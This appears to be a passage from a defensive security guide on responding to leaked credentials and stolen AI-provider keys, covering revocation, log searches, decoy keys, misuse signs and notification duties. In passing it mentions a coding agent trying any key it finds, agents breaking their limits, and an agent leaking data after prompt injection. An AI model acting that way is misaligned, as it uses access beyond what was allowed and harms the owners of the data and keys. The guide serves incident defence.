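| First hour | Revoke the credential at the issuer | The issuer lists it as revoked |
| First hour | Try the old credential | Every service that used to accept it refuses it |
| First hour | Work out its reach | There is a written list of systems and further credentials |
| First hour | Stop automatic deletion of logs and copy those that expire soonest | Someone has opened the copies and checked the dates they cover |
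| First day | Search the logs for every use since the exposure began | Someone can explain each use, or has marked it as suspicious |
| First day | Revoke credentials that the attacker could have taken or created | Each one fails the same test as the first |
| First day | Disconnect affected machines and copy their disks | Investigators have the copies |
| First day | Warn people whose keys or data may be at risk | They have what they need to protect themselves |
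| First week | Rebuild affected machines from clean sources, then give them new keys | No new key has been on an infected machine |
| First week | Finish the search and correct earlier notices | Any remaining gaps in the logs are on record |

Two people can do the first-hour steps in parallel, but revocation shouldn't wait until the logs have been checked. The single harmless call described earlier tests whether the credential has been revoked, and only a refusal to authenticate counts as evidence that it has. Gateways need repeated tests, because a copy of the gateway may keep accepting a revoked virtual key until its cache expires.

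The log search should start from the date of exposure, which may be months before anyone noticed the leak. If the logs don't go back that far, the correct finding is "unknown", not "no misuse".

Investigators have to search everything the attacker could read for credentials that may have been stolen. They also have to look for access the attacker may have created through new users, virtual keys, connected apps or rules about which outside identities a cloud account trusts. The wfx attacker changed such cloud settings to get back in after victims had replaced their keys.

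Teams also have to decide how many credentials to replace. In October, LiteLLM revoked all of its credentials, not only the tokens that Wang believes the attacker could have reached. That is sensible when the attacker had owner's rights, because a link missing from the graph could leave them with a working key. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced only some of its credentials after its March break-in, which left the attackers a way back in. If the exposed key had narrow permissions and complete logs show no unexplained use, replacing everything would cause a lot of disruption for little benefit.

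New keys should go only to clean machines. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) analyses malware in LiteLLM's October release that could have stolen new provider keys as soon as a team put them on an infected machine. Teams may need to rebuild urgent services on the first day so that those services can have new keys.

Replacing a signing key takes an extra step, which is giving customers a way to tell the new key from one that an attacker has published. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. A week later it added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post and reported that GitHub now showed the change as verified.

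### Revoking at once or waiting

Immediate revocation can stop a service that customers depend on. Waiting until a replacement is ready makes sense only if:

Chance of misuse during the wait × loss from misuse < cost of the outage

Suppose revoking the key would cause an outage costing $20,000, and misuse could cost $2 million, the figure used earlier for the invented master key. Waiting to revoke it is better only if the chance of misuse during the wait is below 1%. Nobody can be that confident about a key that has appeared in public. For the forgotten key with a $500 spending cap, immediate revocation would never be worth a $20,000 outage.

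The formula leaves out the fact that the team can end an outage by installing a new key but can't get copied data back. The worst-case loss can also far exceed the bill for stolen computing. According to Read and McCarthy, the hosting company Zeabur is shutting down because of its October incident.

If an administrator can't revoke an exposed key immediately, they may be able to restrict it within minutes by limiting it to the application's own address, removing its most dangerous permissions or lowering its spending cap. These restrictions reduce the risk while a replacement is prepared, but an attacker who controls the application's machine can still use the key. Someone should set a deadline for revocation and be ready to revoke the key sooner, at the first unexplained call.

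The choice is much easier if the team has prepared for it. A named owner can approve the outage, and an inventory of copies shows which programs need the new key. Issuers that allow two valid keys at once make a change without downtime possible:

1. Create the second key and give it to every program on the list.
2. Watch the first key's log until legitimate calls stop.
3. Revoke the first key and test that it fails.

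The overlap is harmless in a routine change, but after a leak it lets the thief keep using the key. A team that has practised the change can keep the overlap to minutes. It can rehearse by replacing one production key each quarter and timing the work from the decision to replace the key until a test with the old key fails. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends drills that cover reporting and recovery as well as detection. At least one rehearsal should take place at night, since LiteLLM lost almost an hour waking the people who could remove its Docker images.

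### Signs of misuse in an AI deployment

One case from Read and McCarthy shows that misuse of a stolen key can begin with little activity. The thief made a single call to Amazon's model service from a home internet address, during a one-minute sweep that tested several organisations' keys. The thief tried Claude Fable 5.1 first and, when that failed, got an answer from Opus 5.5. For the next few days, a small program made 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the key still worked.

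Four days after the first call, calls from dozens of addresses tested models from different makers, one after another. A few hours later, a script read the account's usage limits, and the bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. The thief made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or more than seven a second, before someone shut off the key. About 90% succeeded, partly because the key let the thief spread the calls over many regions to avoid each region's limits.

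At 120 calls a day, the quiet period would have added fewer than 500 calls. That probably wouldn't have set off a spending alarm, but an alarm for calls from a new address or to a previously unused model could have gone off four days before the flood.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a model the application never uses, especially a failed call followed by a cheaper model | Provider's or gateway's usage log | A developer trying a new release |
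| Requests to list models or read usage limits | Cloud audit log | A new deployment or monitoring tool |
| A jump in spending | Provider's bill, by key and by hour | A fault that makes the same work cost more |
| New gateway routes, MCP servers, administrators or virtual keys | Gateway's audit log, if someone has switched it on | An ordinary change that nobody announced |
| Missing numbers in the sequence of pipeline runs | Repository's run history and audit log | Someone tidying up old runs |

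Spending can rise for reasons other than theft. In July, a fault in two versions of LiteLLM broke prompt caching for some customers using Claude Code on Amazon's cloud, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same work. Comparing the number of calls with the cost would have helped distinguish this fault from theft, which normally raises both.

Most organisations check too rarely to act on early signs that a credential has been leaked or misused. In a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security company Sophos, reported in the trade magazine Security Management (2026), only 17.9% said they monitor continually for leaked credentials, and 31.4% said they check quarterly. If leaks happen at random times, a quarterly check finds them after about 45 days on average. Continual monitoring for unusual logins was a little more common, at 24.1%.

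### Decoy keys

A decoy key looks real but gives access to nothing of value, and any attempt to use it triggers an alert. The team creates an account without useful permissions, connects its log to the alert system and leaves the account's key where an intruder would search, such as in a settings file or a runner's home folder. Each location should have its own key, so the alert shows where the intruder found it.

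eSecurity Planet describes Wiz's decoy LiteLLM and MCP servers, which recorded cryptomining, prompt injection and credential theft. These servers show what attackers are doing on the internet, while a decoy key on a company's own runner can show that someone has searched that runner.

False alarms usually come from people and tools that are doing their jobs. If a team plants 50 decoy keys and its own secret scanner tests each one every month, the scanner alone will cause 600 alerts a year. Developers may copy a decoy by mistake, and a coding agent may try any key it finds while fixing a failed login. The scanner can skip decoys by comparing each key's fingerprint with those of the decoys, so it doesn't need a readable list that an intruder could use to avoid them. Ignoring every alert from the scanner's address would be riskier, because an intruder may take over that machine.

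If nobody can explain an alert from a decoy credential, the team should treat the real credentials stored beside it as stolen. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that they are safe, because a thief may recognise the decoy, take only keys for a particular service, or wait months before trying any of them.

### Who has to tell whom

In the two cases Read and McCarthy traced, the thief stole the keys from a supplier, but the supplier's customers had to revoke them. In one case, a warning on the second or third day would have come too late to prevent the first call, but in time to prevent almost all of the 800,000 that followed. The supplier needs to tell each customer which keys were exposed, since when, and which addresses to search for in the logs.

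No general rule yet defines these duties for AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people ("SI" is NIST's new term for AI). Its list of future work includes evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities among model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and users. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response.

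*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST meeting slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which organisations often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither necessarily reaches a customer who has to change a key the same day.

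The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes notifying affected parties, government and the public, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test powerful agents. Its definition of a "control incident" covers agents that break their limits without being instructed to, and it counts a planted instruction as an instruction. A company whose agent leaks data after a prompt injection would therefore have to treat the leak mainly as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

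Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, then asked a defence official to design the reporting process. Organisations that only use models still have to rely on data-protection law, industry rules and their contracts, so their supplier contracts should set a deadline for warning about exposed keys.

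Organisations also need an address for incoming warnings, and someone to monitor it outside office hours. The joint guidance recommends such a channel, and the poor response to GitGuardian's emails suggests that many companies don't have one that works.

A first notice is often incomplete. In March, LiteLLM told users of its official Docker image that they were not affected, which saved them unnecessary work. In October, it left its mistaken early explanations online and linked to the corrected account, so readers could see which of their decisions had relied on the mistakes.

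### What an assessor should ask to see

A closed ticket doesn't prove that a key is dead. LiteLLM had identified its exposed keys as needing revocation, and one still worked months later. An assessor should pick a past leak, or a rehearsal if there has been none, and ask for:

- the issuer's record of when it revoked the old credential, and a later test in which that credential failed
- the list of other credentials within reach, with the same two pieces of evidence for each
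- the log search, including its start date, the systems it covered and any gaps
- the build records of replaced machines, showing that they received new keys only after the rebuild
- the notices to customers and suppliers, with the times they went out

The assessor can then choose one live key from the inventory and ask its owner to replace it within an agreed period. If the owner can't say which programs will fail, the organisation isn't ready to revoke that key in an emergency.
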